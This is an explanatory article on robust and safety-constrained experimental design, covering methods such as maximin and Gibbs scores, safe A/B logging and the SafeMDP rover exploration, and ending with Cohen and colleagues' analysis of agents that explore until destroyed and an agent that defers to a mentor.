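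This design is odd for an A/B test because nobody gets version A, so the experimenter has to compare the results for B with prior beliefs about A. If those beliefs are wrong, the test can't correct them. The simulation didn't penalise this reliance on prior beliefs, because it drew the true rates from the experimenter's own prior. It also measured how accurately the experimenter estimated the rates, not how often they would have picked the better version.

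Most of the improvement came from the belief update rather than the design. At α = 0.147, a rival method described below assigned 39 subjects to A, almost the ordinary split. With each subject still weighted by 0.147 in the update, the error was 0.076. About six sevenths of the improvement from 0.106 to 0.071 was therefore possible without moving everyone to B.

An experimenter who knew about the drift might even have a reason to keep both groups. With κ at 19, moving the 41 subjects from A to B raises group B from the equivalent of 15 independent subjects to 17, but loses the equivalent of 14 in A. The power α doesn't capture this because it discounts every subject equally, while under drift each extra subject in a group adds less information than the one before. The one-group design still had slightly lower error in the simulation, so the unstated priors must matter too.

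The experimenter has to set α before seeing any data. Abdulsamad and colleagues call it a subjective choice, like the prior, and leave open how to adjust it as results arrive. They could identify 0.147 as the best of their eight values only because they knew the true rates. An experimenter who was too suspicious and chose 0.011 would have done worse than with the ordinary method.

In their other example, a linear regression whose noise had heavier tails than the model assumed, α had little effect on the error. With the best design for each α, the error was 0.257 at α = 1 and 0.247 at α = 0.056. The choice of design had a much larger effect, since random designs at α = 1 gave an error of 0.682.

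### Choosing between noisy scores

In the A/B test, the computer can calculate I_α exactly. For most models it has to use nested Monte Carlo. To avoid being misled by its errors, Abdulsamad and colleagues draw the design at random from a policy,

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(λ·Î(x)),

where π₀ is a starting distribution, such as a uniform one, Î(x) is the estimated score, and λ sets how far to trust the estimates. The approach takes its name, PAC-Bayes, from a branch of learning theory that deals with "probably approximately correct" conclusions. The theory supplies a lower limit on the policy's true average score that holds with a stated probability. The limit is the estimated average minus two deductions, one for moving away from π₀ and one for errors in the estimates.

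The policy was tested on a linear regression with ten unknowns, where the true scores could also be calculated. Performance was measured by regret, the gap between the best possible score and the score of the chosen design. With 16 outer and 16 inner draws, the average regret was 0.077 for the policy and 0.327 for a naive optimiser that maximised the noisy estimates. With 256 outer draws and still 16 inner draws, the figures were 0.018 and 0.282. The naive optimiser barely improved, probably because the number of inner draws controls the bias.

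The policy's advantage over the naive optimiser has little to do with wrong models, because it also appears at α = 1, which is ordinary experimental design. There the naive optimiser lost about 10% of the best score and the policy lost 2.5%.

The proof doesn't explain the advantage, however. The deduction for estimation error is proportional to λ divided by the number of outer draws, and the tests used a λ of one million. At α = ½, the deduction is then at least 970 nats even with 256 outer draws, while the scores were only a few nats. This makes the guaranteed minimum score so far below zero that it is uninformative. The experimental result is still good, but some of it may be due to the different search algorithms that the two methods used.

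### When some of the readings are corrupt

A power below 1 discounts all data equally. That is reasonable when a drift affects everybody in a group, but not when an instrument usually works and occasionally gives a wild reading. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski use a more flexible update called the generalised, or Gibbs, posterior:

posterior ∝ p(θ) × exp(−ω·ℓ(θ; x, y)).

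The loss ℓ is high when θ fits the outcome badly, and the learning rate ω sets how much weight the data get. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, this is the maximin update with ω in place of α.

The experimenter can also choose a loss that discounts only suspicious readings. The main one that Barlas and colleagues use, weighted score matching, gives each reading the weight

w(y) = 1/√(1 + (y − γ)²/c²),

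where γ is the predicted reading and c is a tolerance. For a normal model, the precision that a reading adds is proportional to w². A reading that matches the prediction counts in full, and one that is 3c away counts a tenth as much. Early in an experiment the prediction itself is poor, so a small c would discount good readings. Barlas and colleagues start with a large c and shrink it on a fixed schedule.

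They choose designs by the Gibbs EIG. This is the average divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior, with each outcome weighted in proportion to

the average over the prior of exp(−ω·ℓ(θ; x, y)).

These weights represent how much the experimenter trusts each outcome and need not be the outcomes' probabilities. Outcomes the experimenter would distrust in the analysis therefore also carry less weight in planning.

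One test was again to locate two hidden signal sources with 30 readings. Each reading had a 30% chance of corruption, which lowered it by three to seven standard deviations of the noise. If a corrupted reading close to a source is five standard deviations below what the true location predicts, the ordinary update multiplies the probability of that location by about 0.000004, relative to a location that predicts the reading exactly. The ordinary method is then unlikely to take more readings there. In the run that Barlas and colleagues illustrate, it failed to find both sources, while their method concentrated its readings around them.

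The next table compares the methods over 20 runs. The figures are distances between the distribution of predicted readings and the distribution of true, uncorrupted readings, so 0 is a perfect match. In the last column, the true noise had a standard deviation of 0.8, but the model assumed 0.5.

| Designs | Update | Model right | 30% corruption | Noise level wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EIG | Ordinary | 0.0001 | 0.124 | 0.046 |
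| Ordinary EIG | Weighted | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Gibbs EIG | Weighted | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| Random | Weighted | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.073 |

With corrupted readings, the full method cut the error by more than two thirds. As in the A/B test, the update accounts for about six sevenths of the reduction. The remaining difference, between 0.051 and 0.039, is about as large as its standard error, so 20 runs are too few to show that the Gibbs EIG produced better designs here. When only the noise level was wrong, the ordinary method did slightly better than either alternative.

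The protection can increase error when nothing is wrong. In a drug study with five blood samples, half of them corrupt on average, the full method reduced the error from 0.516 to 0.367. With the right model and clean samples, it raised the error from 0.111 to 0.348. The comparison also depends on the measure. By root mean squared error, the ordinary method did better even with corrupt samples, at 1.92 against 3.03 for the full method. Barlas and colleagues put more weight on the distance between distributions.

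A third problem was to learn a person's preferences by offering them pairs of shopping baskets. Random pairs combined with a robust update did about as well as pairs chosen by the Gibbs EIG.

Barlas and colleagues used a different learning rate in each problem, from 0.2 to 1, and chose it knowing how they had set up the simulation. When they used 0.4 instead of 1 in a linear regression with a poor prior, their method learned too slowly and performed worse than the ordinary one. They acknowledge that experimenters still need a way to set the learning rate before collecting any data.

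### Which approach is principled?

Abdulsamad and colleagues call the use of Gibbs posteriors in experimental design "ad hoc" because the user simply supplies a loss. They instead derive both the update and the score from one worst-case problem. Barlas and colleagues reply that this maximin approach amounts to using a power of the likelihood, so it can't accommodate a loss designed for a particular problem, such as outliers. They also hold as a principle that the same loss should govern both the analysis and the choice of design.

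Both derivations follow from their starting points, but an experimenter doesn't have to accept those starting points. The power α appears because Abdulsamad and colleagues measure both information and model error by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nobody knows that the true error is small by that measure. The experimenter also has to pick α without evidence, just as a user of Gibbs posteriors has to pick ω and the loss.

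In the A/B test, with minus the log-likelihood as the loss, both groups would update their beliefs identically and disagree only about the split. The choice of split changed the error only from 0.076 to 0.071. That comparison used an early version of the Gibbs EIG in which the outcome weights did not add up to one. Their total varied with the split, which affected the ranking of designs. Barlas and colleagues have since corrected this, and the two scores now agree exactly in linear regression.

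When readings are corrupt, the choice of loss matters more than the derivation. In the search for two sources, the Gibbs method had an error of 0.087 when it raised the likelihood to a power and 0.039 when it weighted the readings. The maximin approach can only raise the likelihood to a power. However, weighted score matching needs a likelihood that is differentiable in the outcome, so it does not apply directly to the counts in an A/B test.

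### Planning with a second model

*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2023) also uses a Gibbs posterior for the analysis, but predicts the outcomes with a separate "designer distribution". This distribution should be flexible enough to come closer to the truth than the model does. It doesn't have to be useful for anything else, because nobody will fit it to the data. If the experimenter plans to fit a polynomial, for example, the designer distribution can give every distinct input its own unrelated mean. The experimenter would learn almost nothing about the curve's shape from fitting such a model, but it can represent any curve. For the A/B test, the experimenter could plan with drifting rates and still analyse the results with a simpler model.

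Barlas and colleagues object that experimenters often can't name a distribution close to the truth, and they also object to planning with one set of assumptions and analysing with another. In a linear regression, they compared the Gibbs EIG with a version of this approach and found errors of 0.077 and 0.097 when the model was right, and 0.480 and 0.489 with outliers. But they used the suspect model as the designer distribution, which Overstall and colleagues advise against, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method performs when used as intended.

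The choice of design can affect what the experimenter is estimating, even with a perfect forecast of the outcomes. Gibbs inference estimates the parameter values with the lowest expected loss, and these can depend on where the experimenter measures, as the slope did in the straight-line example.

Another option is to enlarge the model used in the analysis by adding flexible components, such as Gaussian processes. Abdulsamad and colleagues cite 2025 work by Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth as one example of this approach. The reactor engineers did something similar when they modelled the difference between the plant and their equations.

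For the A/B test, the enlarged model would include the drift, with κ as another unknown. This can improve the experiment by showing a reason to repeat the test on several days, since a single count per group can't distinguish a drift from a different long-run rate. If the rate drifts independently each day and κ is 19, fifty subjects on one day give about as much information about the long-run rate as 14 independent subjects, while five subjects on each of ten days give about as much as 42. Changing α couldn't have revealed this benefit, because α doesn't represent the cause of the extra variation.

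The prior can also be wrong. In 2022 Go and Isaac considered worst cases among priors close to the experimenter's own. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe the resulting score as a risk-sensitive average of the information gains. The one-group A/B test shows why the prior needs separate attention, since the experimenter's estimate for A comes entirely from the prior.

### The risk of learning little

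Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, start from a different worry. Even if the model is right, an experiment with a high EIG can turn out to be uninformative, and an expensive experiment may allow no second attempt. They choose the design with the highest value of

EIG − λ × variance of the information gain,

where λ sets how strongly the experimenter dislikes variation. In problems that included locating the source of a contaminant, with and without buildings in the way, this led to designs with much less variable results and a competitive EIG.

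The formula resembles the approximation to the maximin score, although the variance in that approximation also includes uncertainty about θ that remains after the outcome is known. A known drawback of variance as a measure of risk is that it penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. The X-ray of the machine yields 3 bits with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so its gain has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2.16. If λ is 1 per bit, its score is 1.2 − 2.16, or −0.96. Doing no experiment scores 0, so the formula ranks it above the X-ray, although the X-ray can only help. Shen and Huan acknowledge that their criterion lacks the consistency of some other risk measures, and chose it because it is simple to analyse and compute.

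### Robust designs can be dangerous

The scores proposed by Abdulsamad, Barlas, Overstall, Shen and their colleagues all measure the value of what the experimenter learns, and none includes a term for harm. Go and Isaac's change to the average and Forster and colleagues' change to the model also don't limit harm by themselves. "Robust" here means that the information gained is less likely to fall short of what was expected.

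Robustness in this sense can make an experiment more dangerous. The X-ray doesn't touch the machine, and its EIG is 1.2 bits. A test at load 4 has a lower EIG, 1 bit, and breaks the machine half the time. But the load test always yields exactly 1 bit, so its maximin score is 1 bit at every α. When α is below about 0.78, the X-ray's maximin score is less than 1 bit, so the robust choice is to load the machine. With the mean-variance score, the choice switches in the same way when λ exceeds 0.093 per bit.

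Something similar can happen in the A/B test. The maximin design gives everyone the version the experimenter knows less about. If A is an established product and B is new, that raises the number of people exposed to B from 59 to 100. The extra exposure may not matter if B is a new button colour, but it would if B were a drug.

The robust belief update might still help a separate safety rule, because it usually leaves the experimenter less certain. Suppose B may go on sale only if the probability that it harms more than 10% of users is below one tenth. The table shows the experimenter's conclusions after trying B on 100 people, with an ordinary update and with the robust update at α = 0.147. The optimistic prior expects B to harm 2% of users and carries as much weight as 40 earlier subjects.

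| Prior | People harmed, out of 100 | Probability that the risk exceeds 10%, ordinary update | The same, α = 0.147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every risk equally likely | 5 | 5% | 44% |
| Optimistic | 12 | 34% | 5% |

The robust update gives all the evidence less weight, so whether it is cautious depends on the prior it falls back on. With the vague prior, it is more cautious and keeps B off the market. With the optimistic prior, it discounts the evidence of harm, and B passes even though 12 in 100 people were harmed.

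An experimenter who wants protection against both a wrong model and harm needs a safety constraint with its own worst case, because the distribution that makes an experiment least informative is generally not the one that makes it most harmful. Suppose the model puts the risk of harm at 5%, and the experimenter allows for a divergence of up to 0.1 nats from the model. The highest risk among distributions within that limit is about 17%. To keep the worst-case risk below 5%, the experimenter could accept only designs whose risk under the model is below about 0.3%.

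## Choosing a treatment when the final decision must be safe

A doctor choosing a treatment for a new patient can sometimes learn more without putting anyone at risk, for example by finding out how earlier patients fared. The risk then comes from the treatment the doctor chooses. Reducing uncertainty about every parameter of the model is a poor way to prepare for that choice, because many parameters don't affect it.

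Suppose treatment A would give the new patient a benefit of 5 points, and treatment B would give either 4 or 6, with equal probability. The doctor has time to follow up one of two earlier patients. The first took A and was so unlike the new patient that the result has no bearing on the choice. But that result has eight equally likely values and would determine one of the model's parameters, so its EIG is 3 bits. The second patient took B and resembled the new patient. That follow-up would show whether B is worth 4 or 6, with a 10% chance of error, so its EIG is 0.53 bits. A doctor who maximises the EIG would follow up the first patient and learn nothing that helps them choose between A and B.

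### Information about the best treatment

Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, apply the EIG to a different unknown, namely which treatment is best for the new patient. Let π be the list of posterior probabilities that each treatment has the highest expected benefit, and π′ the same list after one more result. The doctor requests the result with the highest value of

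H(π) − the average of H(π′),

where H is the entropy and the average is over the possible results. In the example, H(π) is 1 bit. Following up the patient who took A would leave it there. Following up the patient who took B would change the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The doctor would then choose B only if the result favoured it, which raises the average benefit from 5 to 5.4.

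This score ignores how much is at stake. If B were worth either 4.9 or 5.1, the follow-up would still provide 0.53 bits, but the average benefit would rise by only 0.04. With several new patients, the method adds their entropies, so it may settle a trivial choice for one patient before a serious choice for another. *Action-BED* (2026) avoids this by training design policies to minimise the expected loss from the decision itself, an idea it traces to Lindley and to the statistician Philip Dawid.

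Filstroff and colleagues tested their method on 400 artificial patients with four treatments, 747 patients from a medical study with three treatments and simulated outcomes, and 606 people with suspected knee osteoarthritis. For the knee patients, the decision was which of five times to schedule the next follow-up. In each of 200 runs per data set, the method started with 50 or 100 known outcomes and selected ten more to obtain before making a decision for one new patient.

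The new method improved the share of correct decisions more than any alternative on all three data sets. On the knee data, the alternatives, which included random choice and the ordinary EIG, hardly improved decisions. Another alternative sought information about the new patient's own outcome under a given treatment, and it also did poorly. A sharper prediction for a treatment that is already clearly worse doesn't help the doctor choose. The main drawback is computing time, since the computer has to refit the model for every imagined result of every candidate.

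### The best option within an unknown limit

Filstroff and colleagues' score accounts for side effects only if the doctor includes them in the benefit. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) treats safety as a separate condition. It describes each option by a list of features, z. An option's value is z·θ and its harm is z·μ, where θ and μ are unknown, and it is safe if its harm is at most γ. Each test gives one noisy reading of value and one of harm. Because the model is linear, testing one option also gives information about others with similar features.

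The value gap is how far an option's value falls below that of the best safe option. The safety gap is γ minus the option's harm, so it is negative for an unsafe option. The experimenter can rule out an option by showing either that it is unsafe or that it is inferior, whichever is easier. The table adapts an example from Camilleri and colleagues, using invented numbers and a harm limit of γ = 0.5. The options share no features. The number of tests needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to 1/gap².

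| Option | Value | Harm | Value gap | Safety gap | What to show | Relative number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | It is safe | 6 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.40 | It is unsafe | 6 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.02 | It is worse than option 1 | 3 |

There is no need to decide whether option 3 is safe, which would take about 2,500 tests on the same scale, or to compare the values of options 1 and 2, which would take about 400.

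The experimenter does not know the gaps at the start, so the method works in rounds and halves its tolerance for error each time. Each round begins with tests of harm, and spends little on options that already look clearly safe, clearly unsafe or clearly inferior. It then tests the differences in value between the remaining options and a good one that it has certified as safe. With one safety constraint, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the number of tests is at most

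min over λ of max over z of V(z) / (|S(z)| + G(z) + e)²
+ min over λ of max over z of V(z − z\*) / (U(z) + G(z) + e)².

Here λ is the share of tests given to each possible measurement, and V is the variance of an estimate under those shares, scaled to a single test. S is the safety gap, U is the amount by which an option exceeds the limit, and z\* is the best safe option. G is the shortfall in value compared with the best option that is safe by a margin of at least e. The margin e can't be smaller than the final tolerance, ε, and each line uses the e that makes it largest. The first line measures how much testing is needed to determine safety, and the second measures how much is needed to compare values. An option with a large gap of either kind takes less testing to rule out.

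Designs that aim to learn only about value or only about safety can need many more tests than designs that address both. Camilleri and colleagues constructed a case in which designs aimed only at value need a number of tests proportional to 1/ε³, while their design needs 1/ε². In another case, designs aimed only at safety need 1/ε^1.5, while theirs needs 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the single-aim designs need 100 times as many tests in the first case and 10 times as many in the second, ignoring constants.

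Only the option chosen at the end has to be safe, so the experimenter may try unsafe ones while learning. This would be unacceptable in a first drug trial or a quadrotor flight, where each test can do harm, and Camilleri and colleagues leave safety during exploration as an open problem. Even the final option can exceed the limit γ by up to ε. An experimenter who needs the original limit to hold could run the method with a limit of γ − ε, but this would exclude some safe options.

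In the paper's main practical test, the options were rules for predicting from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A rule was safe if few enough of its positive predictions were false. Requiring only the final decision to be safe suits this test, because looking up a person's income to check a prediction doesn't put a bad rule into use. A simplified version of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given rate of false positives.

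### Exploring at a small average cost

An online platform can't test new recommendations without showing them to users, but it can limit the average loss. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021), a policy is a set of probabilities for choosing each action, such as which item to show. The production policy is the one already in use, and the logging policy collects data. The logging policy's average reward must be at least a fraction α of the production policy's, for any true action rewards between 0 and 1.

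Companies commonly follow the production policy with probability α and otherwise choose an action uniformly at random. This is safe because the random choices can't earn less than zero, but it gives extra data to actions that already have plenty. Zhu and Kveton illustrate this waste with three actions and an α of 0.8. The last column shows how much data is needed to estimate the least-tried action equally well.

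| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Relative amount of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| 80% production, 20% uniform | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 | 1.77 |
| 55% production, 45% uniform | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.480 | 1.27 |
| Water-filling | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.480 | 1 |

The mixture with 45% uniform choice explores as much as a mixture safely can, but water-filling does better. It first gives each action 80% of its production probability, which comes to 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, and then adds the remaining 0.20 to the lowest probabilities. Raising action 1 to 0.24 uses 0.16, and actions 1 and 2 split the last 0.04, so both end at 0.26. No safe policy can do better if the rewards are completely unknown, because any policy that gave an action less than 80% of its production probability would break the limit if that were the only action with a reward.

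Earlier data can permit more exploration by indicating which actions are better. Suppose the production policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and α is 0.9. If the second action probably has twice the reward of the first, the best safe policy chooses them with probabilities 0.33 and 0.67. The usual mixture would need 44% more data to reach the same precision. If the first action is probably better, an even split is safe. In 50 runs with images of handwritten digits as actions, Zhu and Kveton's design never violated the safety constraint and was nearly as precise as an unconstrained design.

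The guarantee applies to the average reward over users, not to each user, and it requires that rewards are never negative. Suppose action 1 in the table harms people and has a reward of −1, while the other two actions each have a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.8 under the production policy and 0.48 under the water-filling policy, or 60% as much. Rescaling the rewards so that the lowest is zero restores the guarantee, but only for the average of the rescaled rewards.

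### A second test before launch

The version that looks best after exploration may do so only by chance. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses exploration to pick one new version out of many, then compares it with the current version in a fresh A/B test. The company launches the new version only if it passes on every metric, such as revenue and safety.

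Zhang and colleagues find each version's lowest chance of passing on any single metric, then pick the version for which this is highest. They give an example in which picking the version most likely to pass on all metrics together would favour a harmful one. Version T1 improves both metrics slightly and has a 44% chance of passing on each, so it has a 19% chance of passing on both. Version T2 greatly improves one metric and passes on it 99% of the time. It makes the other metric slightly worse, but that metric is so noisy that T2 still passes on it 30% of the time. T2 is therefore more likely to pass on both, but Zhang and colleagues' rule picks T1, because its lowest chance is 44% and T2's is 30%.

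Their rule makes a bad choice less likely, but the more basic problem is that the test is lenient. With 100 subjects, a version passes if the posterior probability of an improvement is above 67%. Raising this threshold to 95% would cut T2's chance of approval from 30% to about 3%, but it would also cut T1's from 19% to below 1%. Only a larger validation test could reliably distinguish the two.

The exploration phase splits its budget into stages and drops the weaker half of the versions after each, while giving noisier versions more subjects. The probability of picking the wrong version is at most

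6M·log₂A × exp(−T / (2H·log₂A)),

for M metrics, A versions, T subjects and a difficulty H that rises as the versions become harder to distinguish. The proof assumes that the experimenter knows how noisy each version is. In simulations with 27 versions, one metric, 500 subjects for exploration and 100 for validation, the chosen version passed more than 80% of the time, even when noise levels varied widely. Older halving methods did much worse in those cases. Nothing in the method limits how many users see a poor version during exploration.

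### Measurements for a constrained decision

Some newer methods include the safety constraint when they calculate a measurement's value. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) compute, for each possible result of a measurement, the lowest-cost decision that would meet a chance constraint under the resulting posterior. They then choose the measurement for which these decisions have the lowest average cost. They also tried a limit on the average over the worst cases.

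In one problem, a doctor takes a single blood sample and then chooses the smallest dose that reaches a target concentration with probability at least 80%. The EIG is highest for a sample at hour 17, but samples at hours 22 to 23 lead to lower doses. In an epidemic model, the EIG is highest on day 5, while the cost of a suitable quarantine is lowest between about days 7 and 10.

These results cover only part of the safety problem. When no dose or quarantine met the constraint, Go and colleagues assigned that case the average cost of the cases where one did. A measurement therefore doesn't score higher for warning the doctor that no safe dose exists.

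The decision can also depend on effects missing from the model. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, 2026) found that ordinary decision-aware designs can quickly produce confidence in a choice that a small hidden effect would overturn. Harikumar's alternative favours data that lead to a stable choice, and its decisions held up better when such effects varied.

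### If the goal changes

Data gathered for one decision may be of little use for another. If the manufacturer withdrew option 1 from the earlier table, the doctor would know that option 2 was unsafe but know almost nothing about option 3, because the method had saved effort by gathering little information about it.

Maximising the EIG is only a partial remedy. David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when adding noise to its results can simulate the other's. Neither of the doctor's two follow-ups yields results that can be simulated from the other's in this way, so which is better depends on the decision. The EIG is higher for following up the patient who took A, but a doctor choosing between A and B needs data from the patient who took B. Choosing by EIG therefore also assumes something about how people will use the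 data.

Preparing for every possible goal can take a lot of data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how a company can use data from one recommendation system to predict the performance of another. If the company knows nothing about the new system or the rewards, uniform exploration gives the best protection against the worst case. But in a simulation with 10,000 items, where the new system would show only the ten best, 1,000 observations of items that looked promising were as useful as 100,000 uniform ones.

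A company needs much less data if it prepares for only a few likely goals. Douglas and colleagues show that it should then base the logging policy on the average of the squared probabilities with which the possible systems would choose each item. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new system will show only item 1 and a 10% chance that it will show only item 2, and the items are equally popular. The best logging policy shows item 2 a quarter of the time. If clicks are rare, evaluating item 1 then takes about a third more data than if the company had shown only item 1, but the company also has data on item 2 in case the plan changes.

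Sometimes this protection barely reduces the expected information gain (EIG). In Go and colleagues' blood-sampling problem, the later samples that led to lower doses had an EIG comparable to the maximum. When several measurements are about equally useful for the decision, the experimenter can choose the one with the highest EIG.

Someone other than the experimenter may also make the final decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that more information can then do harm. Suppose a drug is worth 1 if safe and −9 if not, so approval makes sense only if the probability of safety is above 0.9. The regulator, however, approves any drug with a probability above 0.5. If the probability is 0.4 now, the regulator rejects the drug, for a value of 0. A trial that moves the probability to 0.6 or 0.2 with equal chance leads to approval half the time.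 Approval at 0.6 is worth −3 on average, so the trial lowers the expected value from 0 to −1.5.

The experimenter usually can't change the regulator's rule. Iqbal and Rainforth therefore train a design policy to minimise the loss from others' decisions, either averaged over the rules they might use or under the worst of those rules. In problems including clinical trials and image acquisition, these designs often did substantially better than designs that ignored the rule.

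## Exploring when a mistake cannot be undone

A doctor who follows up one earlier patient can still follow up the others, and a quadrotor starts each test flight from the same place. A rover on unknown ground has less freedom, because each move changes which moves are possible next. It can drive into a crater without breaking any limit and then be unable to get out because every slope is too steep to climb.

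Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare safe exploration to skiing, where a careful skier avoids a valley that has no lift. They point out that most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Their method allows only plans from which the explorer can recover, but it has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step.

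### A safe way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proposed SafeMDP, a method that needs less computation. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model made up of states, such as squares on a map, and actions that lead from one state to another. The engineers know where each action leads, but they don't know each state's safety value. A state is safe if that value is at least h.

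SafeMDP extends SafeOpt to this setting. It certifies states in the same way and takes each reading at the most uncertain expander. But a certified state joins the permitted set only if the rover can reach it in one move from that set and can return to it through certified states. The rover drives to each reading by the shortest safe path.

The route back may be long and may cross squares the rover has never visited, as long as the model shows they are safe. In each round, the algorithm checks only for a route back to the previous permitted set. But the engineers must start with a seed whose states all connect to one another, so these routes join up and the rover can always travel safely between any two permitted states.

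The theorem has the same assumptions as SafeOpt's and the same formula for the number of readings. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the rover passes through is safe, and the rover eventually certifies, to within an error ε, every state it could safely reach and return from.

### Mars on a computer

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of Mars, using an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover can travel only 20 metres before it needs new instructions from Earth, so a rover that could judge safety for itself would cover more ground. The NASA rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the test used a stricter limit of 25°, which allows a climb of 0.47 metres from one square to the next. There was no limit on descents.

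Suppose the rover stands at a height of 10 metres, next to a square at 9 metres. Driving down is allowed, but climbing straight back up is not. A method that checked only the next move would let the rover drive down. SafeMDP would allow the move only if the model had certified another way up, for example through squares at 9.4 and 9.8 metres.

The map had a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave. Over 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. A version with no safety limit and a rover that moved at random both crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Another version kept both safety rules but measured wherever it was most uncertain, whether or not the reading could certify new squares.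 It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

These comparisons clearly show that the rover needs both the safety limit and the return condition, but they are weaker evidence for the probability in the theorem. The engineers fixed β, the square of the bound's multiplier, at 2, so the multiplier was only about 1.4. Under the model, a climb whose lower edge lay exactly on the limit would have about an 8% chance of being too steep. The engineers also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration on this grid, and a rover on new terrain would have no finished map to tune it on.

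SafeMDP also assumes that each move leads exactly where the engineers expect. If each step of a 50-step return route carried a 1% chance of sliding into the crater, the rover would fail to get back about 39% of the time. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) addresses this case with a method that learns unknown, random transitions and uses analogies between situations to predict the outcomes of actions it has not yet tried.

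### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

A rover that stays out of the crater never learns what is inside. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) argues that an agent that insisted on finding out would face a worse problem. An agent here is any program that repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its value is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

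An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its value approaches the best achievable from its current position. Even an agent stuck in a pit where every action earns nothing meets this modest requirement, because it can do no better from there.

The theorem applies to any event E, such as the agent's destruction. E is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause E with at least some probability ε. Cohen and colleagues assume "No Heaven", which means the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. They prove that, with probability 1, E either happens or stops being accessible. If E is destruction, they call the second outcome incapacity, because an advanced agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has probably lost most of its abilities.

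The proof depends on environments that the agent can't rule out. Suppose each pull of a lever has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, and the agent pulls it 1,000 times and then never again. A second environment is identical up to the 1,000th pull, but in it the next pull brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's observations fit both environments equally well. In the second, one more pull would give the agent a value of 1, but it never pulls again, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.

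The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent must keep pulling the lever forever. It survives n pulls with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 pulls and 0.004% for 1,000. Possible hidden reward makes an ambitious method leave its seed, which is the reverse of the argument about two identical-looking machines, where possible hidden danger kept a cautious method at its seed.

The theorem needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent already receiving almost the maximum reward would lose nothing by leaving the lever alone. The demand for optimality in every computable environment matters more, because it forces the agent to act on the possibility, however improbable, that pull 1,001 leads to paradise. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent's designer gives up optimality in such environments. It also gives no timescale, so it doesn't show that a thorough explorer will be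 destroyed within any particular period.

An agent that simply maximises its expected reward does give up exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B either gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never gives anything. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to "never" and 1/4 to "from the first step". Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Trying B once at the start, and returning to A if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, which is more than the 0.5 from always choosing A. But if B fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops exploring and may never get B's reward.

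### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues instead propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human or an existing program known to be safe. Their agent, Mentee, calculates the expected information gain, which is how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's habits by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

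In a simulated 10 by 10 grid, some squares gave rewards and others were traps that imposed a penalty of 30 per step forever. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than the mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The comparison with the other agents slightly favors Mentee, because none of them had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. Mentee explores safely, but it can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

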